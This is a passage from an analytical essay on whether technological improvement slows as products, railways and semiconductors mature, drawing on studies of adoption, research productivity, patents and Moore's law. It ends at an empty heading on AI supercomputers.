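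### Woo and Magee's test

Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, directly tested whether improvement slows as adoption proceeds. They studied 18 products, each of which had reached more than half of its potential American users. Fifteen were household products, from the car and the washing machine to the DVD player, and the other three were farm tractors and hospital CT and MRI scanners. They could only include products that had performance data, so the selection problem applies here too.

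The study matched each product with the domain that provides its main function. Five appliances share electric motors, three kinds of computer share microprocessors, and CD and DVD players share optical storage, so the 18 products depend on only 11 domains. The improvement rates range from 2.8 per cent a year for tractor engines to 47.5 per cent for MRI. The number of transistors on a microprocessor grew at 36.3 per cent a year, doubling every 1.9 years, in line with Moore's law. Some of the series have few data points. The one for electric motors has 13 for 1881 to 1993, and the one for MRI has six for 1980 to 2006.

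Woo and Magee measured adoption by how many percentage points of penetration (the share of potential users who have the product) each product gained per year. They calculated this separately for three stages: launch to 10 per cent, 10 to 30 per cent and 30 to 50 per cent. The car took 17 years to reach a tenth of American households, or 0.59 points a year, and the DVD player took three years. They avoided fitting logistic curves partly because the result depends on an estimated ceiling.

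Faster-improving products spread faster early on. The correlation between improvement rate and adoption speed was 0.53 in the first stage, 0.38 in the second and 0.34 in the third. In Woo and Magee's regressions, an extra 10 percentage points of yearly improvement goes with about 36 per cent faster adoption in the first stage, or 24 per cent after adjusting for price and type of buyer. The unadjusted effect in the third stage is 18 per cent and not statistically significant. Woo and Magee attribute the decline to saturation, but with so few products the drop from 0.53 to 0.34 could easily be due to chance.

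I'm tempted by a duller explanation of the correlation itself.

The products that improved slowly are nearly all vehicles and appliances launched before 1940, and those that improved quickly are electronics and scanners launched from 1965 on. Buyers may have adopted the later products faster for reasons other than their rate of improvement, such as higher incomes, and the regressions do not adjust for launch date.

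The second part of the study is more relevant to the railway argument. If improvement comes from firms competing for a new market, it should slow as the market fills and competition eases, but if it depends on the technical characteristics of the domain, it should continue. Woo and Magee calculated each product's improvement rate up to the year its penetration reached 10 per cent, and again up to the year it reached 50 per cent.

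The second rate was lower for ten products and higher for eight. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each change, gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if slowing down and speeding up were equally likely, ten or more of 18 products would slow down 41 per cent of the time. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of each change, gave 0.91. Woo and Magee conclude that improvement does not slow in the later stages of adoption.

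### Problems with the test

The biggest problem with this test is that adoption had mostly not slowed yet. In Woo and Magee's data, 14 of the 18 products spread faster between 30 and 50 per cent penetration than between 10 and 30, and only dishwashers and MRI scanners spread more slowly. On a logistic curve, yearly additions peak at half the ceiling, so a period that ends at 50 per cent penetration stops about where the slowdown begins. Woo and Magee also suggest that improvement continues after diffusion is complete, but this test cannot show that.

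The later periods also contain the earlier ones, because both start in the same year. For washing machines, the improvement rate of electric motors was 5.5 per cent for 1881–1929 and 3.5 per cent for 1881–1966. If these are treated as simple averages, motors improved by only about 1 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966. A slowdown of more than 4 percentage points therefore appears in the test as a slowdown of 2 points. This matters less for the sign test, which uses only the direction of each change, because the overlap tends to shrink changes rather than reverse them.

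Sharing domains leads to some odd results. The years 1972 to 1999 count as the later period for personal computers but the early period for laptops, so the same microprocessor series shows a slowdown for one and a speed-up for the other. Electric motors are used in many products besides washing machines, so there is little reason to expect motors to stop improving when most households have a washing machine.

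With only 18 cases, the test also has little power to detect a real slowdown. At least 13 of the 18 products would have had to slow down to reach the sign test's usual 5 per cent threshold. If 70 per cent of all products slowed down, a sample of 18 would reach that threshold only about half the time, even if every product had its own domain. Woo and Magee got the same result when they left out the shared domains, but that left even fewer cases.

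For ten domains in their data, the performance series continues beyond the year in which a product reached 50 per cent penetration, so one can roughly compare the rate up to that year with the rate for the whole series.

| Domain | Product | Rate up to 50% penetration | Rate for the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engines | Car | 12.7% (to 1925) | 7.1% (to 1971) |
| Electric motors | Refrigerator | 5.0% (to 1940) | 2.9% (to 1993) |
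| Tractor engines | Tractor | 3.9% (to 1954) | 2.8% (to 1964) |
| CT scanning | CT scanner | 84.5% (to 1985) | 36.7% (to 2006) |
| Camera sensors | Digital camera | 15.8% (to 2006) | 15.6% (to 2008) |
| Microprocessors | Personal computer | 31.8% (to 1999) | 36.3% (to 2006) |
| Magnetic tape | Videotape recorder | 14.4% (to 1994) | 24.6% (to 2004) |
| Optical storage | CD player | 25.7% (to 1995) | 27.2% (to 2004) |
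| Wireless data | Mobile phone | 18.8% (to 2001) | 26.0% (to 2009) |
| Internet backbone | Internet | 32.8% (to 2002) | 35.9% (to 2004) |

Five rates fell and five rose, although the fall for camera sensors is negligible. All five that rose are for technologies that store, process or carry information. The clearest falls are in engines, motors and CT scanning. By the same rough averaging, piston engines improved by nearly 13 per cent a year before 1925 and by less than 4 per cent a year afterwards.

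So improvement doesn't always continue at its old pace once half the market has the product, but information technologies did well on this comparison. Their data series end between 2004 and 2009, and some run only a few years past the 50 per cent mark, so they provide little evidence about what happens in a saturated market.

### Railway productivity after the building stopped

American railways provide a longer record, with decades of data on both sides of the network's peak in 1916. The usual measure is total factor productivity, output divided by a weighted total of inputs. *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910* (Fishlow 1966) combines freight and passenger traffic into one output index and gives labour a weight of 52 per cent, capital 38 and fuel 10. *The Adversity/Hysteresis Effect* (Field 2010) covers the Depression. The table compares productivity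 growth with the growth of the network. The productivity figures up to 1910 are calculated from Fishlow's index.

| Period | Network growth per year | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 13% | 1.8% |
| 1860s | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| 1870s | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| 1880s | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 1890s | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 1900s | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| 1929–41 | -0.6% | 2.9% |

Productivity growth did not track the growth of the network. It was fairly slow in the 1850s, when the network was growing fastest, and it rose slightly in the 1890s, when network growth collapsed. Fishlow estimates productivity growth at 2.2 per cent a year for 1870–1910 and, using data from the economist John Kendrick, at 2.7 per cent for 1909–53, even though output hardly grew after 1920. Mansfield (1965) used a different method in *Innovation and Technical Change in the Railroad Industry* and estimated technical change at about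 3.0 per cent a year for 1917–59, but he advises readers to treat this figure with caution.

Productivity can rise without innovation, which weakens this evidence for separating the two kinds of curve. A company has to build a whole line before it can run the first train, and later trains use the same track, so running one more identical train on a half-empty line raises productivity without any new idea. Fishlow found that railways had $73.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output in 1839, and only $3.70 by 1910. He estimated that fuller use of capital might account for a sixth to a third of productivity growth over that period.

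Fuller use mattered in the Depression too. According to Field, railways increased their output by 5.5 per cent between 1929 and 1941 while cutting working hours by 31 per cent and the number of freight cars by 26 per cent. Ton-miles of freight per car rose by 42 per cent, but the average car's capacity rose by only 9 per cent, so bigger cars explain at most about a quarter of the gain. Much of the rest came from better logistics, such as running fewer empty cars. Field argues that debt, lost traffic and scarce credit pushed railways to get more out of what they had.

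Extending the period by one year, to 1942, raises his estimate of railway productivity growth from 2.91 to 4.48 per cent a year, which implies that productivity rose by more than a quarter in that year alone. That is too large a gain for engineers to have made in a year, but wartime traffic could have produced it by filling the trains.

Measures of the equipment itself are closer to an innovation curve, and they are less favourable because they show slower growth in the later period. Fishlow reports that the capacity of freight cars more than trebled between about 1870 and 1910, or at least 2.8 per cent a year, and that the load a car could carry per ton of its own weight doubled. From 1929 to 1941, average capacity grew by only 0.7 per cent a year. The pulling power of locomotives more than doubled in the earlier period, growing by at least 1.7 per cent a year, while that of the average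 steam locomotive grew by 1.1 per cent a year from 1929 to 1941. These are averages for all the equipment in use, and railways bought little in the Depression, so they probably understate what manufacturers could build by 1941. They also leave out diesel locomotives, which were just beginning to replace steam.

### Fewer inventions, steady productivity

Mansfield also used a list of important railway inventions, compiled by the economist Jacob Schmookler, to test two ideas. One was that major inventions become rarer as an industry ages, because each improvement leaves less to improve. The other was that inventions follow investment. For each year from 1870 to 1950, he related the number of inventions to the date and to railway investment three years earlier.

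He found some support for both. With investment held constant, the number of important inventions per year fell by one every 50 years. For the inventions that Schmookler considered most important, the decline was statistically significant but the link with investment was not. For patents, the link with investment was significant but the decline was not.

The decline in inventions was slight before 1930 and became appreciable only later, well after the network had stopped growing. Mansfield warns that the data are very rough and that recent inventions are hard to judge, so the list may leave out some from the later years. Productivity growth had not slowed by the time he wrote, though he suggests the shortage of inventions may not have had time to affect it.

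His figures on adoption make such a delay plausible. Major railways took about 15 years to start using diesel locomotives, 25 to start using centralised traffic control and 30 to start using car retarders, the trackside brakes that slow wagons in sorting yards. Once diesels made up 10 per cent of a company's locomotives, they took nine years on average to reach 90 per cent. Some of the productivity growth after 1930 may therefore have come from the spread of older inventions, so growth could have stayed steady for decades even while railway engineers were producing fewer new ones.

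## Counting ideas: patents, research effort and research productivity

Slow adoption may not be the only reason railway productivity held up as important inventions became rarer. The number of ideas can follow a quite different curve from the performance they lead to.

### Steady ideas, exponential performance

Suppose that engineers have 35 useful ideas about chipmaking every year, and that each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by 1 per cent. After t years the number has grown from P0 to

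P = P0 × 1.01^(35t)

The engineers have 70 ideas every two years, and each idea multiplies the number by 1.01. Because 1.01 to the power of 70 is almost exactly 2, the number doubles every two years, as in Moore's law. The engineers have no more ideas in the fortieth year than in the first, so an exponential performance curve doesn't show that ideas are arriving faster.

This works only because each idea raises the transistor count by a percentage. If each idea added 1,000 transistors instead, the number of ideas needed to stay on the same curve would double every two years, and we could not tell from transistor counts alone which was happening. For chips, a percentage gain is often the more natural assumption. A process that makes every transistor 30 per cent shorter and narrower roughly doubles the number that fit on a chip, whether the old chip held a thousand or a billion.

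### Research productivity in semiconductors

Even if ideas arrive at a steady rate, each one may take more work to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split progress into two factors:

improvement rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes, as in the example above, that a constant flow of ideas produces a constant percentage improvement. For chips, it uses a steady improvement rate of 35 per cent a year, which is Moore's law expressed as a continuous rate.

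"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing the research and development (R&D) spending of dozens of semiconductor firms by the wages of highly educated workers. The OECD explains that the resulting "effective number of researchers" is the number of scientists the money could employ if firms spent all of it on salaries. A firm that spends $100 million a year when a scientist costs $100,000 counts as 1,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 400 and spends the rest of the money on equipment.

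The effective number of semiconductor researchers rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the rate of improvement stayed the same, so research productivity fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level. This is a fall of 6.7 per cent a year, continuously compounded (ln 18 ÷ 43 years). The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep Moore's law going.

In the growth model behind these estimates, research productivity falls as performance rises:

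research productivity = δA^(-β)

Here A is the number of transistors on a chip, δ is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If A grows by 35 per cent a year while research productivity falls by 6.7 per cent a year, β is 6.7/35, or 0.19. Each doubling of the transistor count then lowers research productivity by about an eighth.

With these numbers, one can estimate what would have happened if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level. The improvement rate, g, would have been proportional to A^(-β), so its own percentage rate of decline would have been βg. Solving that equation gives, after t years,

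g = 35%/(1 + 0.067t)

The improvement rate halves in 15 years and falls to 9 per cent by 2014. Over the whole period, the number of transistors on a chip grows just over a thousandfold, instead of more than three-millionfold.

This calculation includes no physical limit, so chips never stop improving, but the improvement is no longer exponential. Anyone who extends Moore's law is therefore also assuming that research effort will keep growing or that something will make research more productive. This is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the history of railway mileage, although the slowdown it predicts is gradual.

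The extra effort could come from AI systems instead of people. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding AI systems as researchers is what faster growth requires. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short online post, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. It predicts that the second effect will outweigh the first in the long run, because growth has sped up over most of history.

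### How much did research effort grow?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to both the definition of an idea and the measure of effort. They calculate that if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers became 64,197 times as productive between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors more than a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971.

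Bloom and colleagues concede in their paper that the percentage definition is a convenience, and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. In a reply published with the criticism, they add that ideas have no natural unit. For a forecast of Moore's law, the narrower question about exponential growth is the useful one, because the forecast is about that growth, however ideas are defined.

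The measure of effort matters more, because chips improved at a nearly constant rate and the whole estimated fall in research productivity therefore comes from the estimated rise in effort. Some of that rise has little to do with chips. For example, only about 10 per cent of Intel's patents in the 2010s were in semiconductors. When Bloom and colleagues left out research unrelated to semiconductors, the estimated rise shrank from 18-fold to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues suggest that it might shrink to fourfold if half of the remaining research was on things like solar cells and sensors.

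| Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years for effort to double |
|---|---|---|
| 18-fold | 6.7% | 10.3 |
| Eightfold | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Fourfold | 3.2% | 21.5 |

Guzey and colleagues then make two more assumptions. The first is that the best engineers left for software, so the typical semiconductor researcher might have slipped from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th and produced a quarter as many ideas. That would cancel the remaining rise. The second is that ageing, bureaucratic firms made it twice as hard to get ideas into production. Under both assumptions, ideas would have become easier to find.

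They present this as a hypothetical exercise and consider it implausible that the number of researchers needed for each doubling stayed constant. The last two assumptions also give little reason to expect the trend to continue cheaply, because each doubling still cost firms more if they had to hire weaker engineers or became slower with age.

Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure accounts for differences in talent, because weaker researchers earn less and therefore add less to R&D spending. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay follows talent so closely. For example, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was earning $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates.

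Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use earnings data to estimate how much the average ability of researchers has fallen. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s, and they argue that this expansion brought in less able people. People who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving were below average in ability. In their model, average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

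This estimate covers all American research. If the effect were as large in semiconductors, and the wage adjustment captured none of it, the 18-fold rise in effort would shrink to about ninefold. Ekerdt and Wu expect the effect to fade once the share of workers in research stops rising. Models of this kind predict nearly twice the long-run growth rate when they separate this effect from the permanent difficulty of finding ideas.

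Semiconductors are also only one way to compute. Guzey and colleagues point out that economists a century or two ago would have had to study gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and would have learned little about transistors from them. Computing can progress steadily even while research productivity falls within one technology, if new technologies replace old ones often enough.

### Patents per dollar of research

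Another objection is that improvement in output is a poor measure of ideas. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in farming, where the yields of major American crops grew by a steady 1.5 per cent a year between 1969 and 2009 while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold. But Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* points out that plant breeders could keep developing better seeds and yields would still stagnate if farmers didn't buy them.

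Average crop yield mixes innovation with deployment, because it also rises when more farmers plant an existing seed. National productivity has the same problem. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. This problem hardly affects the semiconductor estimate, because selling more copies of a chip doesn't change the number of transistors on it.

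Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, use patents as a more direct count of ideas. They matched American patents to census records of firms and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. Asterisk, writing about an earlier version of the research, puts the increase at 50 per cent for the average firm, but adds that the ratio varies too much to be sure it rose. Within firms, a 10 per cent increase in R&D spending tended to come with 2.6 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 per cent more by 2016.

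Patent counts can change even when the flow of ideas does not. A court may let firms patent things they could not patent before, the patent office may approve weaker applications, or firms may start to patent inventions they would once have kept secret. Fort and colleagues give each five-year period its own baseline in their regressions, which removes the effect of any change that affects all firms alike, but not of one that mainly affects a single industry, such as a ruling on software patents. The simple ratio of patents to dollars is not corrected for either kind of change.

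Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. According to Asterisk, firms now produce three times as many of these per R&D dollar as in 1977. Patent growth also predicts growth in a firm's sales per worker at least as well as it used to, which would be surprising if firms were just patenting more trivial ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that some ideas are never patented, and that these might matter more for growth.

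Their results are compatible with the semiconductor estimate. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73 per cent in the 1970s to 12 per cent in the 2010s, while the share held by firms in information, management and professional services rose to 66 per cent. Much of the rise across the economy may therefore have come from software and services, and chip research could have become much less productive at the same time.

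More ideas per dollar may also not speed up progress. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, finds that R&D now raises a firm's productivity more than it used to, but that inventions seem to become obsolete sooner as rivals overtake them. Each firm could then get more from its research without the industry as a whole progressing any faster.

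### Huebner's peak in 1873

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) made the much broader claim that technology had reached about 85 per cent of an economic limit and would reach 95 per cent in 2038. Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took a published list of important events in the history of science and technology and kept the 7,198 that had occurred since the Dark Ages. He divided the events per year by the world's population and fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth, which peaks in 1873. American patents per head peak in 1916.

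The patent series fits this story only partly. Reason's *Creative Accounting* notes that patents per head had halved by 1985 but were back at 75 per cent of their peak by 1999. The count alone cannot show whether Americans had become more inventive or had merely started to patent more.

A bigger problem is that Huebner divides the number of innovations by population. He acknowledges that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but the world's population grew faster, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 6.1 billion in 2000. Technology improves according to the total number of ideas, regardless of population. If the population doubled while engineers kept having 35 ideas a year, Huebner's rate of innovation would halve and Moore's law would continue as before. Even in his own calculation, the level of technology kept growing exponentially after 1873 because the population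 was growing, and it fell noticeably behind the exponential only from the mid-twentieth century.

His rate is a crude measure of research productivity that counts everyone in the world as a researcher. Like the semiconductor figures, it is evidence that ideas have become scarcer relative to the number of people who might have them.

Huebner gets the 85 per cent by dividing the number of events so far by the number that his curve predicts for all time, which implies that about 1,300 important events were still to come. If each improved technology by 1 per cent, together they would improve it by a factor of several hundred thousand. The predicted total also depends on the fitted curve holding for the rest of history, and Grübler's railway fits showed how unreliable such extrapolated totals can be.

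Others accepted some decline but interpreted it differently. Modis expected a long, slow decline that mirrored the earlier rise rather than a collapse, according to *A dark age of Innovation?* (2005). A review of Huebner's article, quoted in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), suggests that people care less about new technology once it has met most of their needs. Innovation would then slow because people put less effort into it, and plenty of ideas might remain.

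### Inventions that nobody has recognised yet

Lists of important inventions also undercount recent ones. Compilers usually recognise an invention as important only after it has spread, but they record it under the year it was invented. A list published in 2004 is therefore likely to leave out many inventions from the 1990s that later proved important.

Suppose that inventors produce exactly ten important inventions every year, and that the chance that compilers have recognised one after a years is 1 - exp(-a/30), which makes the average delay 30 years. A list published in 2004 would then look like this:

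| Year of invention | Important inventions | Number on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 1944 | 10 | 8.6 |
| 1974 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1994 | 10 | 2.8 |

The list shows a fall of about 70 per cent, even though inventors' productivity did not change. A 30-year delay is plausible, since Mansfield found that major railways took about that long just to start using car retarders.

A count of important inventions partly measures deployment. If two equally good inventions appear in the same year and buyers adopt only one, a list of important inventions will probably include only that one. Slower adoption would lower the count for recent decades even if inventors were having as many good ideas as ever.

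But recency bias cannot explain all of Huebner's curve. In the example, the list already includes 96 per cent of inventions that are a century old, so a decline that began in 1873 must have had some other cause in its early decades. Some errors in his list also inflate the recent count of ideas. It has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, though flying an existing shuttle again is mostly deployment. Huebner argues that deleting minor improvements of this kind would make the recent decline steeper.

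Raw patent counts avoid the wait for recognition, because the patent office records each patent when it grants it. But they give a trivial patent the same weight as the telephone, and Schmookler found that railway patents followed investment in railways. Weighting patents by importance brings back part of the delay, since citations and breakthrough scores both depend on later patents. These scores at least measure influence on other inventors, which does not require large sales. Compilers of invention lists can avoid most of the bias by stopping 50 years before publication, but such a list published today would end in 1976, five years after the semiconductor estimates begin.

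## Splitting a hardware trend into better parts and more parts

Both innovation and deployment contribute to the growth of totals such as the computing power of AI data centres. Premise 3 of the railway argument is that hardware growth is the same kind of growth as railway growth. This can be true of one part of a total's growth and false of the other, so the size of each part matters.

To separate the parts, write the total as a product:

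total performance = number of chips × performance per chip

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so continuous growth rates add:

growth rate of total = growth rate of number + growth rate of performance per chip

Each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth multiple divided by the logarithm of the total's. If a company's computing power rises tenfold in five years because it has four times as many chips and each is 2.5 times as fast, the extra chips account for 60 per cent of the growth (ln 4 / ln 10 = 1.39 / 2.30) and the better chips for 40 per cent. Percentage increases can't be used to divide the growth because they don't add up to the total. In this example, 300 per cent more chips and a 150 per cent improvement in speed produce a 900 per cent rise in computing power, not 450 per cent.

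The shares split the growth arithmetically but do not show what caused it. The company may have bought the extra chips only because the new ones were so much better.

### Moore's three factors

Gordon Moore (1975) used this method on his own trend in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. He split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into larger chips, finer lines and what he called "circuit and device cleverness". The last two columns below follow from his figures.

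| Factor | Growth, 1959–75 | Share of growth | Doubling time of this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 27% | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 31% | 3.2 years |
| Cleverness | 100-fold | 42% | 2.4 years |
| All three | 64,000-fold | 100% | 1.0 year |

Moore estimated the first two factors from chip areas and line widths. Together they account for a 640-fold increase, and he attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness. For instance, designers had found better ways to isolate components from one another and wasted less of the chip's surface.

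The split changed Moore's forecast. He saw no reason for chips to stop getting larger or lines finer in the next few years, but he thought the gains from cleverness were running out. The most complex chip in his data was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a type of memory that packs its working parts with almost no space between them. Moore thought that better packing could add at most another factor of four, and he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. Removing cleverness from the table entirely gives a doubling time of 1.7 years.

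Twenty years later, Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, compared the forecast with what had happened. The actual trend was very close to the product of the two size factors, a little faster than a doubling every two years. Growth had also slowed immediately, although he had predicted five more years of yearly doubling because he knew Intel was preparing to launch larger CCD memories. Intel never launched them, because stray particles from the packaging could corrupt the stored data. His forecast would have been more accurate if he had relied on the decomposition rather than on his knowledge of Intel's plans.

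By the earlier test of adding an identical unit, transistors per chip is an innovation curve, although Moore's table shows that some of the growth resembles deployment. A chip with twice the area and the same density holds twice as many transistors of the same kind, which is a bit like laying a second track. But a larger chip is also more likely to contain a defect, so manufacturers could enlarge their chips only as they learned to reduce defects. The 27 per cent from larger chips is therefore partly innovation too.

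Cleverness, the leftover factor, is the least reliable because any error in the other figures ends up in it. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that the CCD memory stored 16,384 bits, but Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components and then calculated as if it had 64,000. With 32,000 components, the cleverness factor falls from 100 to 50, and its share of the growth from 42 to 38 per cent. With 16,384, the factor is 26 and the share 33 per cent. Mollick (2006) divides the growth into four factors, separating technical innovation from cleverness, but a finer division helps only if someone can measure the extra factor independently.

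### Which Moore's law?

Tuomi argued in 2002 that people kept changing what Moore's law measured. In 1965, Moore wrote about the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. By 1975, he was plotting the most complex chips available. In the 1980s, people began to describe the law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months, in the early 1990s as a doubling of processor power, and later in that decade as a doubling of computing power at a fixed cost. Tuomi argued that the common versions had not held and that the law was popular largely because people interpreted it flexibly and used data selectively. In *The Pessimist*, the economist Kling read Tuomi's data as suggesting a doubling time closer to three years, whichever version was used.

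In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil focused mainly on price-performance, the calculations per second that a fixed sum buys. He traced it across the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. A failure of some version of Moore's law would not by itself end a trend that had begun decades before the first chip.

A doubling every three years is still exponential. It amounts to 26 per cent a year instead of 59, and to a thousandfold rise over 30 years instead of a millionfold one. Data like Tuomi's can therefore refute the 18-month law without refuting exponential growth. Different measures can also grow at different rates in the same machines, because

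calculations per second per dollar = transistors per chip × calculations per second per transistor ÷ price per chip

Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every three years, the work each transistor does also doubles every three years, and the price of the chip stays the same. Computing power per dollar then doubles every 18 months. Reports that the 18-month law had failed for transistors and that it had held for computing power per dollar could both be true.

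Tuomi's objection to the shifting definitions still matters for forecasting, because a forecaster who switches from transistors to speed, and then to cost, whenever the current measure slows down can never be wrong. Moore joked in 1995 that "Moore's law" had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

### Prices and averages

Measuring price-performance over time is harder than it sounds, because this year's chip differs from last year's in several ways at once. Economists deal with this by constructing quality-adjusted price indexes. In the hedonic version, they collect the prices and characteristics of many models and fit an equation such as

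ln(price) = a(year) + b1 ln(speed) + b2 ln(number of cores) + ...

The *b* terms measure how much more buyers pay for each characteristic. The yearly change in *a* is the price change for a chip of unchanged quality.

Suppose a $200 chip gives way to a $220 chip that is twice as fast, and buyers generally pay 50 per cent more for double the speed. At last year's prices, the new chip would have cost $300, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 27 per cent. The price per unit of speed has fallen by 45 per cent, from $200 to $110. The quality-adjusted price has fallen less because buyers do not value a chip twice as much when it is twice as fast.

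The result depends on which characteristics go into the equation, though this seems manageable for processors. Flamm (2019), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, found that a small set of chip characteristics explains 99 per cent of the variation in benchmark performance between models. A bigger difficulty is that prices also respond to competition. If a new rival forces a chip maker to cut its prices, the index falls without any innovation. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about whether the quality-adjusted prices of Intel processors kept falling at their old pace.

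Manufacturing costs avoid this problem. According to *Measuring Moore's Law*, the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year on average while Moore's law continued. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows by 41 per cent a year. If each transistor became 30 per cent cheaper every year, the cost of making a chip stayed about the same. If each became only 20 per cent cheaper, the cost of making a chip rose by 13 per cent a year, and more than a third of the growth in transistor counts came from spending more on each chip.

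A different approach is to compare the best product available with the average one in use:

total computing power = number of machines × frontier performance × (average performance ÷ frontier performance)

Suppose that frontier performance grows by 35 per cent a year, continuously compounded, and that every machine in use was at the frontier when its owner bought it three years ago. Average performance is then 35 per cent of the frontier. If owners start replacing their machines sooner, so that after five years the typical machine is two years old, the average rises to 50 per cent of the frontier. Over those five years it grows by 42 per cent a year, although the frontier still grows by 35 per cent. The extra 7 percentage points come from faster replacement, which is deployment.

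This comparison can mislead when few people buy the frontier product. Tuomi notes that in a chart Moore published in 1979, most of the chips Intel made in 1977 and 1978 were one to three orders of magnitude less complex than the supposed limit. Improvements in the most complex chip might have had little effect on the chips most customers used.

### Waves in Intel's chip density

Another way to split a trend is to look for successive technologies within it. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, did this with chips from Fairchild (Moore's earlier employer) and Intel between 1959 and 2013. They first removed the effect of chip size by dividing each chip's transistor count by its area.

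The number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later. Chip area doubled every 8.3 years, while density doubled every 17 months at first and every 33 months later. In the later period, the transistor count therefore doubled 0.48 times a year, with area contributing 0.12 doublings and density 0.36. Larger chips account for a quarter of that growth, close to the 27 per cent Moore attributed to them for the years before.

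Burg and Ausubel then fitted the density series as a sum of logistic curves:

density = K1/(1 + exp(-r1(t - t1))) + K2/(1 + exp(-r2(t - t2))) + ...

Each wave has its own ceiling, growth rate and midpoint. Two waves, centred on 1979 and 2008, fitted better than an exponential whose growth rate changes once, and six waves fitted better still. In each of the six waves, density rises about tenfold in roughly six years and then hardly changes for at least three. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the waves to particular technologies, including the metal-oxide-semiconductor transistor commercialised in 1964 and the ultraviolet lasers that manufacturers began using to print circuits in the 1990s.

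If this is right, Moore's law only looks smooth because successor technologies happened to arrive on time. A flat stretch of a few years would also be weak evidence that the whole trend had ended, since progress had paused several times before.

However, the evidence for six separate waves is not very strong. Six logistic curves have 18 adjustable parameters, and the series contains at most one point a year for 55 years. Burg and Ausubel compared the fits using a corrected Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the exponential scored -26, the two waves -40 and the six waves -46. They acknowledge the risk of overfitting but argue that estimating the timing of the waves directly from the data reduces it. Yet they located the waves by searching for steep rises followed by flat stretches, and a noisy exponential would contain some of those too.

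The series also follows essentially one company at a time. New manufacturing processes arrive in steps, so one company's best density will tend to jump and then stay level until the next process is ready. Singh and colleagues raised the same objection to S-curves in performance data generally.

Burg and Ausubel put the fitted ceiling for the last wave at 10^9.95 transistors per square millimetre, but they give its range as 10^6.9 to 10^7.0, so the exponent 9.95 is presumably a misprint for 6.95. Even a correct ceiling would apply only to that wave. Their more speculative curve through all six waves suggests that density will level off after one or possibly two more, but it is fitted to only six points.

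### What money buys

For AI, the most important split is between better hardware and more spending. The roboticist Hans Moravec discussed it in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson and other critics. Moravec had predicted human-level AI on cheap computers in the 2020s, and one critic asked why someone shouldn't buy a supercomputer to get there sooner. Moravec preferred to wait because computing power grows exponentially over time, "compared to the merely linear increases bought by money".

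Moravec had set out the reasoning a few weeks earlier in a simple model, in which computing power in a given year is proportional to spending and its price halves every year. A researcher whose workstation runs 100 million instructions per second needs a machine a million times faster. That is about 20 doublings, so the wait is 20 years. Multiplying the budget by M shortens the wait by log2(M) years. Giving each researcher a hundred times as much money saves between six and seven years, so in Moravec's version of this case they reach the target in year 14.

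For a single increase in the budget, he was right. The increase moves the curve up once, and afterwards the curve rises at the same rate as before. But if spending itself grows exponentially, its growth rate adds to that of price-performance:

growth rate of computing power = growth rate of spending + growth rate of price-performance

Moravec left growing budgets out of the model, although he expected that commercial robots might eventually attract investment "dwarfing any government program". Spending on AI hardware later grew exponentially, but for other reasons.

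### AI supercomputers since 2019

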